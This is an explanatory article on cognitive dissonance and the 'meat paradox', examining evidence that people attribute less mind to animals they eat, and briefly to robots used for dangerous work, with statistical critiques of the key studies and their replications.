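# Cognitive dissonance and the denial of mind to animals and robots that people use

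## What is the claim, and what ideas does it rest on?

Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when their beliefs conflict with each other or with their behaviour. People try to reduce it, often by changing the belief and keeping the behaviour. Since 2010 social psychologists have used this idea to explain how people can be fond of animals and eat them, a conflict that Steve Loughnan, Nick Haslam and Brock Bastian named the meat paradox. Part of their explanation is that meat eaters come to see the animals as having less mind, meaning less ability to suffer, feel or look ahead. *Anti-Robot Speciesism* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2025) extended the explanation to robots that people use for unpleasant or dangerous work.

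Laid out as a chain, the claim runs like this:

1. A person values not harming beings that can suffer.
2. The person uses such a being in a way that harms it.
3. The conflict between the value and the use is unpleasant.
4. The person comes to see less mind in the being, and the harm then seems less wrong.
5. The discomfort falls, and the use continues.

Someone who likes lambs and is about to eat one for Sunday dinner can enjoy the meal if she comes to believe that lambs feel little and foresee nothing, because she then has little reason to object to what happened to this one. The account does not require her to notice that she has changed her mind about lambs.

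Each step is a separate empirical claim that could be false. She might not care about lambs, or she might care and still eat them without feeling any conflict. She might also think lambs have simple minds for reasons unrelated to eating them, and this possibility makes the subject hard to study. Psychologists use the term "mind denial" when people rate a being's mental capacities lower because it is convenient to do so, but a low rating alone does not show that motive.

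### Festinger's theory

The American psychologist Leon Festinger published the theory of cognitive dissonance in 1957. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, a popular account published five years later, Festinger (1962) wrote that dissonance drives a person to change an opinion or a behaviour, much as hunger drives a person to eat. He added that dissonance can last a long time because some opinions and behaviours are very hard to change, whereas there is almost always something to eat. He listed distorting one's perception of the world among the changes that can restore consistency, and mind denial, if it happens, is an example of such distortion.

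An experiment that Festinger ran with James Carlsmith at Stanford shows the reasoning. Students spent an hour on a boring, tiring task and then agreed to tell the next student that it had been interesting and fun. Half of them received $1 for this and half received $20. When someone else later asked for their real opinion, the students with $1 thought noticeably better of the hour than a control group who had told no lie, while the students with $20 had hardly shifted. On Festinger's reading, $20 is a good reason to tell a small lie, so it leaves little conflict behind. A dollar is a poor reason, and since the students could not take the lie back, their opinion of the task moved instead. (Whether classic results of this kind replicate is a question of its own.)

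The meat eater is supposed to be in a similar position, because she treats her dinner as settled but can still change her view of lambs. Good reasons for eating meat should also leave her with less to explain away, as the $20 did for the people who received it.

Festinger expressed the size of the dissonance as a proportion. Take every belief that bears on the act, weight each one by its importance to the person, and work out what share of the total conflicts with the act:

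dissonance = D / (D + C)

D is the combined weight of the conflicting beliefs and C the combined weight of the supporting ones. The value is 0 when nothing conflicts with the act and 1 when nothing supports it. *A General Model of Dissonance Reduction* (Cancino-Montecinos, Björklund and Lindholm, 2020) instead describes the proportion of dissonant to consonant beliefs, which read literally is D / C. This gives different numbers but the same ranking, because whatever raises one ratio raises the other. The paper's example is a person who strongly dislikes the meat industry and finds pork chops on the table at a family dinner. The pleasure of the dinner supports eating them, the dislike of the industry conflicts with it, and how much dissonance the person feels depends on which matters more.

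To return to the lamb example with invented numbers, suppose the diner's belief that lambs suffer has a weight of 6 against eating lamb, and her beliefs in favor of eating it (it tastes good, her family expects it, it is nourishing) also add up to 6.

| | D | C | D / (D + C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6 | 6 | 6/12 = 0.50 |
| She halves her belief that lambs suffer | 3 | 6 | 3/9 = 0.33 |
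| She keeps that belief and adds supporting beliefs worth 6 | 6 | 12 | 6/18 = 0.33 |

The last two rows match because halving D and doubling C give the same ratio whatever the starting values. In this arithmetic, a diner who decides that lambs feel little reduces dissonance as much as one who decides that meat is good for the children. Mind denial is one of several ways to do this, and the ratio gives no reason to prefer it.

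As Cancino-Montecinos and colleagues point out, Festinger never stated when people would choose one way of reducing dissonance over another. He said only that the choice depends on the situation, personality, habit and much else. This makes the theory awkward to test, because a researcher who finds no mind denial can always suppose that the participants reduced their dissonance in another way.

The formula also doesn't reflect how important the beliefs are overall. If every weight on both sides is halved, the ratio stays at 0.50, although Festinger held that conflicts among important beliefs produce more dissonance than conflicts among trivial ones. And nobody can fill in the formula for a real person, because that would mean listing everything the person believes about lamb, which Festinger considered hopeless. The formula can still show whether a given change raises or lowers dissonance.

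There is also reason to expect dissonance to change beliefs about minds, because these beliefs are hard to check by observation. Festinger argued that beliefs resist change mainly because of reality. Someone chewing lamb cannot easily believe that she is not, but she cannot observe what the lamb felt in the same way. In *Don't Mind Meat?*, Bastian, Loughnan and colleagues (2012) cite earlier work in which people judged animals' mental capacities rather inaccurately, and suggest that such judgments may depend more on what people want than on the facts. That is plausible, but people who judge animals' minds inaccurately could overestimate them as easily as underestimate them.

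### The other ways out

The most direct way to end the conflict is to stop eating meat. Sayat and Bozo (2025), in *Meat-eating justifications in Türkiye*, infer from the small number of vegetarians and vegans that only a tiny share of people who feel the conflict do so.

People can also avoid dissonance by keeping meat and animals separate in their minds. As long as they eat pork and beef without thinking about pigs and cows, their concern for the animals doesn't conflict with eating them, and they can go on believing that pigs suffer.

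Meat eaters also justify eating meat by calling it natural, normal, necessary or nice, which mostly adds to C in the ratio. Sayat and Bozo report that when Jared Piazza and colleagues asked people why it is acceptable to eat meat, those four categories covered 83 to 91 per cent of the answers, depending on the sample. But people answer such a question only with reasons they are willing to offer, and someone who copes by not thinking about slaughterhouses has none to offer, so these figures don't show that mind denial is rare.

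Hank Rothgerber's questionnaire on meat-eating justifications tries to measure indirect strategies too. It has items on avoidance, on dissociating meat from animals, and on denial, such as "Animals don't really suffer when being raised and killed for meat". In Rothgerber's student sample, people who scored high on these strategies tended to score lower on direct ones, such as appeals to health or to human superiority. That fits the idea that people can use one strategy in place of another, though a correlation between questionnaire scores cannot show that they switch between strategies.

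People can also trivialise the inconsistency, or think less of those who refuse meat. They may also stop feeling it. Bastian and colleagues concede that many meat eaters feel no dissonance when they eat a steak. They suggest that repeated conflicts over a lifetime settle how a person sees the animals, so that a butcher or a farmer might habitually see little mind in them and have little discomfort left to reduce. This is a reasonable guess, but it is hard to distinguish from the more ordinary possibility that people grow up learning that cows are not very intelligent.

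### Why a conflict should trouble someone about to act

In Festinger's theory, inconsistency is unpleasant, but the theory doesn't explain why. Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones (2007), in *Cognitive dissonance theory after 50 years of development*, accept the original theory and add an explanation, the action-based model. On this model, beliefs carry tendencies to act, so conflicting beliefs pull a person in different directions and make them act less effectively. People therefore reduce the conflict so that they can carry out what they have committed to.

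In the case of meat, the thought that a lamb suffers gives a person a motive to stop eating it. Bastian and colleagues argue that reminding meat eaters where meat comes from should sharpen this conflict, and so should a behavioural commitment, meaning that a person has chosen, or is about to perform, an act that conflicts with their values. Someone who expects to eat lamb has more motive to play down a lamb's mind than someone who expects to eat an apple. This is why experimenters in this field have had people eat meat, or expect to, before rating the animal.

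Festinger concluded that dissonance reduction begins only once a decision is made and its outcome is clear. He drew this from an experiment by Jon Jecker in which high-school girls rated 12 hit records, chose one of two as a gift and then rated all the records again. Girls who received only the record they had chosen now liked it more, relative to the rejected one. There was no such shift among girls who received both records or were still waiting to hear whether they would. The action-based model emphasizes the act still ahead. The two accounts are compatible for a diner who has settled on the lamb but has not yet eaten it, though they would differ for someone still reading the menu.

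Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones (2022) write in *Individual differences in dissonance arousal/reduction relate to physical exercise* that dissonance research had not directly tested whether reducing dissonance helps people act. Their own studies are a modest start. In the first, 93 users of Strava, an exercise-tracking platform, answered a questionnaire on how readily they feel dissonance and how readily they reduce it. Those who reported feeling it more tended to cycle fewer kilometres over the year (a correlation of −0.24), and those who reported reducing it more tended to cycle more (0.20). For running, both correlations were close to zero. Two further studies, which relied on people's own reports of their exercise, found a broadly similar pattern. None of this shows that reducing dissonance makes people cycle further or eat lamb more easily. For now, the model offers a motive for the last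 step in the chain, where the discomfort falls and the use continues, but not much proof that the step works this way.

### Measuring mind, and why it matters morally

Researchers can't directly observe how much mind a person sees in a lamb, so they ask for ratings. Most of them build on work that Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner published in 2007. According to Sayat and Bozo, that work identified 18 mental capacities in two groups. Experience consists of 11 capacities related to feeling, including hunger and joy. Agency consists of seven related to thinking and acting, including self-control and thought.

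In one of their studies, Bastian and colleagues asked participants to rate animals on five of the experience capacities (hunger, fear, pleasure, pain and rage) and five of the agency capacities (self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition and planning). The scale ran from 1, "definitely does not possess", to 7, "definitely does possess". For animals, the ten ratings tended to rise and fall together, so the researchers combined them into one score for mind attribution, the general term for judging how far a being has mental capacities.

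A single score is convenient, but it doesn't show which capacities a participant rated lower, and that matters for the theory. In the invented example, the belief that lambs suffer conflicted with eating lamb for dinner. A participant who lowers her rating of a lamb's ability to plan, but not of its ability to feel pain, also ends up with a lower score, though she has done little to make slaughter easier to accept. The scale's labels also refer to how sure a person is that the animal has a capacity, so a drop from 6 to 5 on pain may mean she is less sure that lambs feel pain, not that she thinks they feel less of it.

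Researchers measure perceived mind because it is tied to moral concern, which is how wrong a person judges it to be to harm, use or neglect a being. In *Revisiting the Motivated Denial of Mind to Animals Used for Food*, Jacobs, Wang and colleagues (2024) write that mental capacities, including the capacity to suffer, are grounds for moral status, and that a being that seems to lack them seems less capable of being harmed. Augustine, Descartes and Kant had all pointed to differences in mental capacity to justify giving animals a lower moral standing.

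Moral concern does not depend only on perceived mind, however. De Freitas and colleagues cite research by Lucius Caviola and others in which people gave more moral concern to humans with severe mental disabilities than to more intelligent monkeys. This is speciesism, which means giving beings different moral weight because of their species. People can do this without being mistaken or deceiving themselves about anyone's mind. A diner can think that lambs have rich inner lives and still eat them, giving them less moral weight because they are lambs.

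### From harmed people to meat to robots

The idea that people think less of those they hurt is much older than the research on meat. *Dissonance, aggression, and evaluation of pain* (1962), published in the same year as Festinger's popular article, considered dissonance together with aggression and judgments of pain. *Dissonance following aggressive behavior with and without social support and choice* (1968) used research involving electric shocks to examine whether it matters that the aggressor had a choice and other people's support. Under Festinger's theory both should matter, because pressure and approval give the aggressor reasons for the act, and such reasons lower dissonance.

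Later researchers studied the denial of mind in particular. Bastian and colleagues cite studies in which people denied minds to others to justify treating them badly or failing to help them. They add that people are most likely to do this when they feel responsible for the harm. Much of this research is described as work on moral disengagement, Albert Bandura's term for the ways people switch off their own moral standards.

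Loughnan, Haslam and Bastian applied the idea to food in 2010, with an experiment on eating meat and the name "meat paradox". Most people condemn cruelty to a person, and the excuse for it usually comes afterwards, whereas eating meat is an ordinary, approved habit that people mean to continue. Bastian and colleagues say they prefer dissonance to moral disengagement as a framework because of this difference, though they grant that their findings are compatible with both.

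In 2017 Bastian and Loughnan developed the explanation into a more general theory of how people escape the paradox. As Jacobs and colleagues describe it, people use a set of psychological mechanisms that resolve the unpleasant conflict between what they believe and what they do. Disparaging vegetarians and calling meat natural or necessary are signs of these mechanisms. Mind denial is particularly important, because how bad it seems to harm an animal depends on the mind people think it has.

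De Freitas and colleagues extend the argument to robots by analogy. People attribute less mind to animals when they exploit them, and may do the same to robots, which are also not human. Someone who rates today's machines as mindless may be right, so to separate motive from fair judgment, the researchers ask participants to imagine a robot indistinguishable from a human in body and mind. They expect people to deny this robot mainly the qualities that nobody can check, such as a soul or consciousness. This is close to Festinger's point that a belief changes more easily when reality does not constrain it. In one experiment, they describe such robots as workers in hazardous environments.

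The least certain part of the analogy is its first step, that people care what happens to robots. Someone who doesn't care has no conflict to reduce by seeing less mind in the robot. Meat eaters often love animals and keep some as pets. But when De Freitas and colleagues interviewed people about perfectly humanlike robots, most preferred humans even after being assured that the robots would be indistinguishable from them, and many eventually gave biology as the reason.

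## Do people see less mind in the animals they eat?

Meat eaters tend to rate the animals they would eat as having less mind than the animals they would refuse to eat. The size of the difference depends a good deal on which animals researchers include and how they average the ratings. The difference does not show that eating an animal lowers anyone's view of its mind.

Bastian and colleagues began with 71 first-year psychology students at an Australian university. They advertised a study of "perceiving animals' mental states" and did not mention meat. The students rated 32 animals on the ten experience and agency capacities. Twenty of the animals were mammals, and the others included chickens, lobsters, a snail and a housefly. The students then rated whether they would eat each animal, how bad they would feel if they did and how morally wrong it would be. The researchers excluded eight students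 who were vegetarians.

Jacobs and colleagues repeated the study online with 959 meat eaters in the United States, whose average age was 40, compared with 19 in the original study. To keep the survey short, they asked each person about eight animals chosen at random from the 32. They also replaced the cow and the sheep with an ox and a pig because they needed cows and lambs for another part of the survey.

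The table gives the correlations between perceived mind and the other ratings. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. The first two columns of figures compare animals, using each animal's average rating, and the last compares people.

| Perceived mind and... | 63 Australian students, across animals | 959 US meat eaters, across animals | The same 959, across people |
|---|---|---|---|
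| willingness to eat the animal | −0.42 | −0.45 | −0.06 |
| feeling bad about eating it | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| how wrong eating it would be | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.24 |

Across animals, the replication nearly matched the original. The extra participants make each animal's average more precise, but the correlation is still calculated from 32 animals, so its 95 per cent confidence interval (−0.69 to −0.12) is hardly narrower than the original's (−0.67 to −0.08).

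Perceived mind is also much more closely related to how wrong people think it is to eat an animal than to how willing they are to eat it. Ratings of mind share about two-thirds of their variation with ratings of wrongness, but only about a fifth with willingness to eat (the squared correlations). This isn't surprising, since people usually have other reasons for refusing to eat animals such as houseflies.

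Bastian and colleagues concede that their correlations may be too high because the students gave all the ratings in one sitting. Someone who has just credited a dolphin with memory and planning may feel obliged to say that eating it is wrong. Jacobs and colleagues argue that averaging over many people should minimise such problems. Averaging should cancel out individual habits, such as ticking high numbers throughout, but it would not remove a desire to be consistent that most people share.

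### Comparing animals and comparing people

According to the dissonance account, eating an animal leads people to see less mind in it. The −0.45 figure describes animals rather than the people who eat them, so it could be the same even if eating them had no effect on how people saw their minds. For example, everyone, whatever they ate, might think that prawns have simpler minds than dogs and prefer to eat prawns.

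Suppose four people rate a dog and a prawn from 1 to 7 (the numbers are invented):

| | Dog: mind | Dog: would eat | Prawn: mind | Prawn: would eat | Average mind | Average would eat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 6 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Ben | 6 | 3 | 2 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| Cara | 7 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Dev | 7 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 5 |

All four people see more mind in the dog than in the prawn and are more willing to eat the prawn, so the two ratings are negatively correlated across animals. Ben and Dev are more willing than Ann and Cara to eat either animal, but both pairs have an average mind rating of 4.5, and the correlation across people is zero.

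The American data are similar. When Jacobs and colleagues compared people's average ratings, the correlation between mind and willingness to eat shrank to −0.06, which is barely statistically significant (p = 0.046).

Most of that correlation may be due to chance in which animals each person rated. Someone who happened to draw the dog, the gorilla and the dolphin would tend to give higher ratings for mind and lower ones for willingness to eat than someone with identical opinions who drew the prawn and the chicken. The published figures allow a rough estimate of this effect. Multiplying the correlation across animals by the standard deviations of the two sets of animal averages gives −0.45 × 0.76 × 1.66, or −0.57. Because each person's averages cover eight of the 32 animals, this is multiplied by 0.75/8, which gives about −0.053. Dividing by the standard deviations of people's own averages,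 1.00 and 1.18, gives −0.045. The random draw alone would therefore produce about three-quarters of the correlation.

Meat eaters who are more willing to eat animals in general see about as much mind in animals in general as other meat eaters do. This counts somewhat against the dissonance account but doesn't refute it. The eight animals a person rated might include a lion, a mole and a housefly but none she had ever eaten. People also use rating scales differently. Someone who tends to give high ratings will appear both more willing to eat animals and more inclined to see minds in them, which could hide a real negative correlation.

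A better test would measure whether the people who eat a particular animal most see the least mind in it. Sayat and Bozo came fairly close by asking 520 people in Türkiye to imagine a cow and rate its mental capacities. The ratings correlated at −0.11 with how much meat people ate, −0.18 with their commitment to go on eating it, and −0.32 with agreement that meat is natural, normal, necessary or nice. All three correlations are in the predicted direction, but the one with how much meat people ate is the weakest. Any adult could take part, so a few vegetarians may account for some of that correlation.

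In the same sample, men ate more meat than women and were more committed to eating it, yet both saw almost the same amount of mind in the cow. If eating more meat made people see much less mind in cows, the men should have given lower ratings, unless another difference between men and women cancelled the effect.

### What the choice of animals does

Possidónio, Graça and colleagues (2019), in *Animal Images Database*, found almost no relation between perceived mind and edibility. They had 509 people in Portugal each rate 12 animal photographs drawn at random from a set of 120. Edibility correlated at −0.05 with the capacity to feel and −0.07 with the capacity to think. Jacobs and colleagues treat this as a conceptual replication (a test of the same idea with different methods) that did not support the original. But Possidónio and colleagues calculated these correlations across the 509 people,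 not the 120 animals. The comparable figure is therefore −0.06, not −0.45, and on that comparison the two studies agree.

The choice of animals matters too. Possidónio and colleagues suggest that their set was too broad: participants rated 70 per cent of the animals as low in edibility, which left little variation for mind to be related to. Jacobs and colleagues point instead to an overabundance of mammals and birds. That is an odd complaint, since 23 of the 32 animals on the original list were mammals or birds. The Portuguese averages for different kinds of animal suggest another reason:

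| | Edibility | Capacity to think | Capacity to feel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bivalves, such as clams | 4.38 | 2.17 | 2.85 |
| Fish | 4.20 | 3.46 | 4.41 |
| Birds | 3.10 | 4.37 | 5.26 |
| Mammals | 2.71 | 5.26 | 5.83 |
| Arachnids | 1.93 | 3.10 | 3.89 |
| Insects | 1.82 | 2.95 | 3.85 |
| Earthworms and leeches | 1.61 | 2.52 | 3.28 |

In the Portuguese study, edibility falls as perceived mind rises from bivalves to mammals, much as in the Australian study. Arachnids, insects and worms are exceptions, because people saw little mind in them but didn't want to eat them. Across all 12 kinds of animal, the averages for edibility and thinking correlate at −0.06. Without arachnids, insects and worms, the correlation is −0.45. The exact match with the American figure is a coincidence, as nine averages are too few to estimate a correlation that precisely. The original list contained one insect and no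 spiders or worms. The correlation depends on which animals a researcher includes, so adding oysters and gorillas could strengthen it and adding spiders could eliminate it.

Jacobs and colleagues also cite a conceptual replication with a more favourable result. In *Too close to home. Factors predicting meat avoidance*, Ruby and Heine (2012) surveyed 608 omnivores on university campuses in Canada and Hong Kong and another 188 online in the United States and India. Participants rated 17 animals, including cows, dogs, eels and rats, and reported how disgusted they would be by the thought of eating each one. In all four groups, participants were more disgusted by the thought of eating animals they considered more intelligent (standardised coefficients from 0.27 to 0.51). They were also more disgusted by the thought of eating very cute or very ugly animals than ordinary-looking ones.

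An animal's perceived capacity for suffering had no predictive value once Ruby and Heine controlled for intelligence, appearance and the capacity to bond with humans, with coefficients between −0.02 and 0.03 in the four groups. This is a problem for the explanation of the meat paradox, which starts from the premise that people don't want to harm beings that can suffer. If harming such beings were the main source of discomfort, the capacity to suffer should predict at least as much as intelligence does.

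The problem may be partly statistical. People who think an animal is clever usually think it can feel as well (the two ratings correlated at 0.66 in the Portuguese study), and when two predictors overlap like this, a regression can attribute most of their joint effect to one of them. Possidónio and colleagues got a different result when they predicted how acceptable people found it to kill an animal for human consumption. Feeling made a small contribution (a standardised coefficient of −0.07), thinking made none that they could detect, and edibility mattered far more than either (0.81). These mixed results make it hard to say which part of an animal's mind a meat eater would most need to deny.

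### Vegetarians, farmers and people in other countries

People who have given up meat see more mind in animals than people who eat it, as we would expect if eating animals lowers the mind people see in them. In the Portuguese study, the 35 vegetarians and vegans rated animals' capacity to feel at 5.63 on average and their capacity to think at 4.87, compared with 4.72 and 3.90 among the 394 people who ate meat without restriction. Both gaps are about 0.7 standard deviations (Cohen's d), where 0.5 conventionally counts as medium. Possidónio and colleagues combined vegetarians with vegans, so we can't tell from their figures whether vegans see more mind than vegetarians do.

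They also combined pescatarians, who eat fish but no meat, with flexitarians, who eat meat only sometimes. This group of 55 people gave ratings of 4.73 for feeling and 3.88 for thinking, almost the same as unrestricted meat eaters. Yet they found it less acceptable to kill animals for food (2.64 against 3.11) and felt more desire to care for them (4.49 against 4.02). If perceived mind simply followed diet, they should have given higher ratings for feeling and thinking, though the group is too small to rule out a slight difference.

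Bastian and colleagues also found a gap between vegetarians and meat eaters in how they rated the mind of a cow or a sheep that spent its time eating grass. The 57 vegetarian students gave an average rating of 5.06, and a separate group of meat eaters gave 4.30. The researchers warn against comparing the two groups directly, because they recruited the vegetarians around a vegetarian restaurant on campus and the vegetarians were about four years older than the meat eaters.

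Someone who is fond of animals may refuse to eat them and think highly of their minds, without either causing the other. The Portuguese vegetarians and vegans also found animals cuter, less dangerous and more like humans. Pet owners in the same study, most of whom presumably ate meat, rated animals' capacity to feel at 4.86, while people without pets rated it at 4.51.

Comparing two animals partly avoids this problem, because general fondness for animals should raise the ratings of both. Possidónio and colleagues describe a study by Bilewicz, Imhoff and Drogosz in which only meat eaters attributed fewer secondary emotions (complex ones, such as hope or shame) to pigs than to dogs. This result fits mind denial better than a general gap between vegetarians and everyone else would, because it concerns an animal that only meat eaters eat. But people who already see pigs as similar to dogs may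 be more likely to become vegetarians, which would produce the same result.

Butchers, slaughterhouse workers and farmers should be an instructive case because they make their living by harming animals or profiting from the harm. Bastian and colleagues offer no data on whether these people see less mind in animals. The nearest evidence in the Portuguese study is that people in more urban areas gave slightly higher ratings for animals' capacity to feel. However, the correlation was only 0.09 and not quite significant, and living in the country is a poor measure of whether someone farms.

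Even a clear difference between butchers and office workers would be hard to interpret. People who see little mind in cattle may find it easier to become butchers, and people who can't stand the work may leave. Farmers also know their animals better than most people do, which could raise or lower their estimate of a pig's abilities. Researchers could learn more by questioning apprentices, and similar people entering other trades, before they start and again a year later.

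Researchers could also compare how much mind people see in the same animal across countries with different food customs. Jacobs and colleagues noticed that the Australians in the original study seemed to find kangaroos more edible than the Americans did. If the dissonance account is right, Australians should also see less mind in kangaroos, relative to other animals, than Americans do. Ruby and Heine propose similar tests with dogs in Canada and Korea and with horses in the United States and Belgium. In their own survey of several cultures, they compared how well perceived intelligence predicted disgust, not how much mind each group saw in a given animal.

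Their survey does show how strongly custom affects what people are willing to eat. In Hong Kong, how often friends and family ate an animal predicted a person's own willingness to eat it, with a standardised coefficient of 0.49 after allowing for disgust. The coefficient was 0.40 among Indians, and 0.14 and 0.12 among white Canadians and Americans. A child who grows up where everyone eats pigs may learn from the same adults that pigs are food and that they are stupid. Countries could therefore differ in how much mind people see in pigs even if nobody feels conflicted about eating them.

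### Which comes first?

None of these comparisons shows whether people see less mind in an animal because they eat it or eat it because they see less mind in it. Bastian and colleagues themselves expected a negative correlation in their rating study on the grounds that people don't like to eat animals with minds, which puts the judgment about mind before the eating. The judgments may also be roughly right. If an oyster really has less of a mind than a dog, people can notice this whatever they eat, and then have fewer scruples about eating the oyster.

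Ruby and Heine found some experimental evidence that thinking about animals' minds affects people's appetite for them. Half of their participants rated the animals' intelligence, capacity for suffering, capacity to bond with humans and looks before answering questions about eating them, and the other half answered the food questions first. On a scale from −4 to 4, average disgust in the Canadian and Hong Kong samples was 1.06 among people who rated the animals first and 0.29 among the others. In the American and Indian samples, the averages were 1.83 and 1.17, although the difference was not significant among the Indians alone. Participants also rated the animals' looks, so thinking about minds may not explain the whole effect. Ruby and Heine reported no test of whether thinking about eating the animals first led people to see less mind in them.

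## Does learning how an animal will be used lower the mind people see in it?

People rate an animal's mind lower after learning that someone will eat it or test products on it. The drop is small for farm animals, at 0.15 points on a 7-point scale in the largest experiment. These experiments keep the animal the same and change what people read about its use, so a difference in ratings can't arise from a preference for eating animals with simple minds. That possible preference made the comparison between prawns and dogs hard to interpret.

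### A kangaroo that other people eat

Anyone who eats beef also thinks of cattle as food, so either fact could explain a meat eater's low opinion of a cow's mind. Bratanova, Loughnan and Bastian (2011), in *The effect of categorization as food on the perceived moral standing*, tried to separate the two by choosing an animal that their participants were very unlikely to have eaten. They recruited 80 Americans online for a study of "Distant Nations" and told them about Bennett's tree kangaroo, which they described as unique to Papua New Guinea and in no danger of extinction. None of the participants had been there. Each of them read one of four descriptions, assigned at random:

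| Description | People | Do people eat it? | Does it die? | Do people kill it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic facts only | 21 | No | No | No |
| Storms often knock it out of trees and kill it | 19 | No | Yes | No |
| Locals collect and eat the ones that storms kill | 19 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Locals hunt and eat it | 21 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Both descriptions of the kangaroo as food also mentioned cooking methods that keep the meat tender and tasty. Participants completed five sentences about the animal, such as "The tree kangaroo is...". They then rated from 1 to 10 how much it would suffer if harmed and how much it deserved moral treatment.

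Both groups who read that people eat the kangaroo thought it less able to suffer than the group who read only the basic facts (p < 0.01 in each case). Killing had no detectable effect, either from storms when nobody ate the animal (p = 0.76) or from hunting, beyond the effect of its being eaten (p = 0.84). Bratanova and colleagues had wanted to check whether people see less mind in anything that comes to harm, or in anything that their own group (here, humans) harms, and found no sign of either.

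The study had about 20 people in each group, though, so it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 standard deviations or more, and it may have missed a moderate effect of killing. Also, no group read that people hunt the kangaroo for something other than food, such as its fur.

The food label had a large effect. Its correlation with the suffering ratings was −0.40, or a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations, though this estimate is rough because it comes from 80 people (95 per cent confidence interval about 0.4 to 1.3). For the overall comparison of the four groups, the paper reports an F statistic, which compares the differences between groups with those within them, of 17.74 and a p-value of 0.003. These cannot both be right, because an F that large would have a p-value far below 0.001. The correlation implies an F of about 5, which fits the reported p-value, so the 17.74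 is probably the mistake.

The label had less effect on how much moral treatment people thought the kangaroo deserved (standardised coefficient −0.19, p = 0.097). Bratanova and colleagues used a mediation analysis to argue that the label reduces moral concern by reducing perceived suffering. People who thought the kangaroo would suffer less did tend to think it deserved less moral treatment. But participants gave the two ratings one after the other, so the analysis can't show that their judgment about suffering caused their judgment about moral treatment.

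Bratanova and colleagues chose a distant people's food so that participants would have no conflict of their own to resolve. They suggest that calling an animal food draws attention to qualities such as flavour and away from those that don't matter to a cook, including its capacity to suffer. In the five sentences, people who had read about the kangaroo as food mentioned food-related qualities 1.65 times on average, and the others 0.03 times. The researchers point out that, if this explanation is right, the label should also make people think less about the colour of the animal's fur, but they collected ratings only of suffering and moral treatment.

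They also may not have kept personal motives out. One of the sentences to complete was "I would like to ... the tree kangaroo if I had the opportunity", and someone who has just written "eat" there may have a slight motive to think that the kangaroo wouldn't suffer much.

### A grazing animal and one bound for slaughter

In the second of their three studies, Bastian and colleagues used animals that their participants did eat. They asked 66 meat-eating students to rate a cow and a lamb on 15 mental capacities, including pain, hunger, hearing, wishes and pride. Both pictures showed the animal surrounded only by grass. With the first picture, students read that the animal would move to other paddocks and spend most of its time eating grass with others of its kind. With the second, they read that the animal would go to an abattoir and end up in supermarkets as meat. The researchers randomly chose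 which animal would be described as going to the abattoir, and the students did an unrelated task for about five minutes between the two ratings.

On the 7-point scale, the grazing animal scored 4.30 on average and the animal bound for slaughter 4.08. When Jacobs and colleagues repeated the experiment with their 959 American meat eaters, the averages were 4.81 and 4.66. They registered the hypothesis and analysis before collecting the data. Only nine people failed a check that they understood what would happen to the animals.

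A drop of 0.15 points is about what would result if each person lowered two of the 15 ratings by one point, or if one person in seven lowered every rating by one point and the rest changed nothing. The original drop of 0.22 is equivalent to each person lowering about three ratings by one point. In both studies, the animal bound for slaughter still scored above 4, the middle of the scale. "Denial" is a strong word for this, because people who have just read that a lamb will go to the abattoir still credit it with nearly as much mind as before.

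Because both papers average the 15 capacities, the same 0.15 could also be a fall of more than two points in pain alone.

The published effect sizes make the drop look larger than it does on the rating scale. Cohen's d was 0.40 in the original study and 0.30 in the replication (95 per cent confidence interval 0.24 to 0.37). Both figures divide the average drop by the standard deviation of people's changes in rating between the two animals, which is possible because the same people rated both. In the replication, this standard deviation was about 0.5, compared with about 1.0 for the ratings themselves, because people disagree a good deal about how much mind a cow has but change their own ratings by fairly similar amounts. Dividing by the standard deviation of the ratings instead gives a d of 0.15 for the replication and 0.26 for the original. The drop is small, but Jacobs and colleagues had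 enough participants to measure it precisely (the interval is roughly 0.12 to 0.18 scale points).

### The animal bound for slaughter always came second

In both studies, everyone rated the grazing animal first and the animal bound for slaughter second. If people give lower ratings the second time they fill in the same questionnaire, perhaps because they are bored or think they were too generous the first time, the ratings would fall just as they would from mind denial.

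Jacobs and colleagues report no sign that order affected their results, but they tested other kinds of order. They checked whether the results depended on seeing the cow or the lamb first, or on doing this experiment before or after the survey of 32 animals. The second check is slightly reassuring, because the first enthusiasm of people who had already rated eight animals should have worn off, yet the drop in their ratings wasn't detectably different.

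In a peer review of the replication, published with Chambers (2024), *Confirmatory evidence that the denial of animal minds explains the "meat paradox"*, Florian Lange points out that any limitation of the original study also affects the new data. His examples concern the survey of 32 animals, but the same is true of the fixed order. With 959 people instead of 66, researchers can measure a general drop in second ratings more precisely, but they still can't tell it apart from mind denial.

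The usual control is to show half the participants the animal bound for slaughter first. Suppose that second ratings always fall by 0.10, whatever the animal, and that news of the slaughter lowers a rating by only 0.05 (the numbers are invented):

| | First rating | Second rating | Grazing minus slaughter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grazing animal first | 4.80 (grazing) | 4.65 (slaughter) | 0.15 |
| Slaughter animal first | 4.75 (slaughter) | 4.70 (grazing) | −0.05 |

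The two differences average 0.05, which is the effect of learning how the animal will be used. A researcher who used only the first order would report an effect three times as large. A control group could instead rate two grazing animals, which would measure the general drop directly. Or each person could rate only one animal, so that nobody is still thinking about the abattoir while rating a lamb in a field.

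Bastian and colleagues had a rough control group of 57 vegetarians, who rated the two animals in the same order as the meat eaters, with average ratings of 5.06 and 5.07. In the researchers' next experiment, people who expected to eat an apple also gave almost the same ratings both times. Both results suggest that second ratings don't fall by themselves. However, vegetarians differ from meat eaters in more than diet. Jacobs and colleagues suggest that they may be motivated to see more mind in animals that people exploit, which could hide a general drop in second ratings. The group was also small, so if their changes in rating varied as much as the meat eaters' did, the margin of error on their average change was about 0.15, as large as the whole effect in the replication.

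Tan, Bastian and Smillie (2024), in *Meating of the Minds*, did vary the order of the two ratings. In their first study, 311 American meat eaters, after exclusions, each chose a meat dish to cook in the coming week. They then rated a cow or a pig on 18 capacities, once as an animal standing in a field and once as an animal going through slaughter, and answered personality questionnaires between the two ratings. The average rating was 4.84 for the animal in the field and 4.64 for the animal going through slaughter. The order made no detectable difference.

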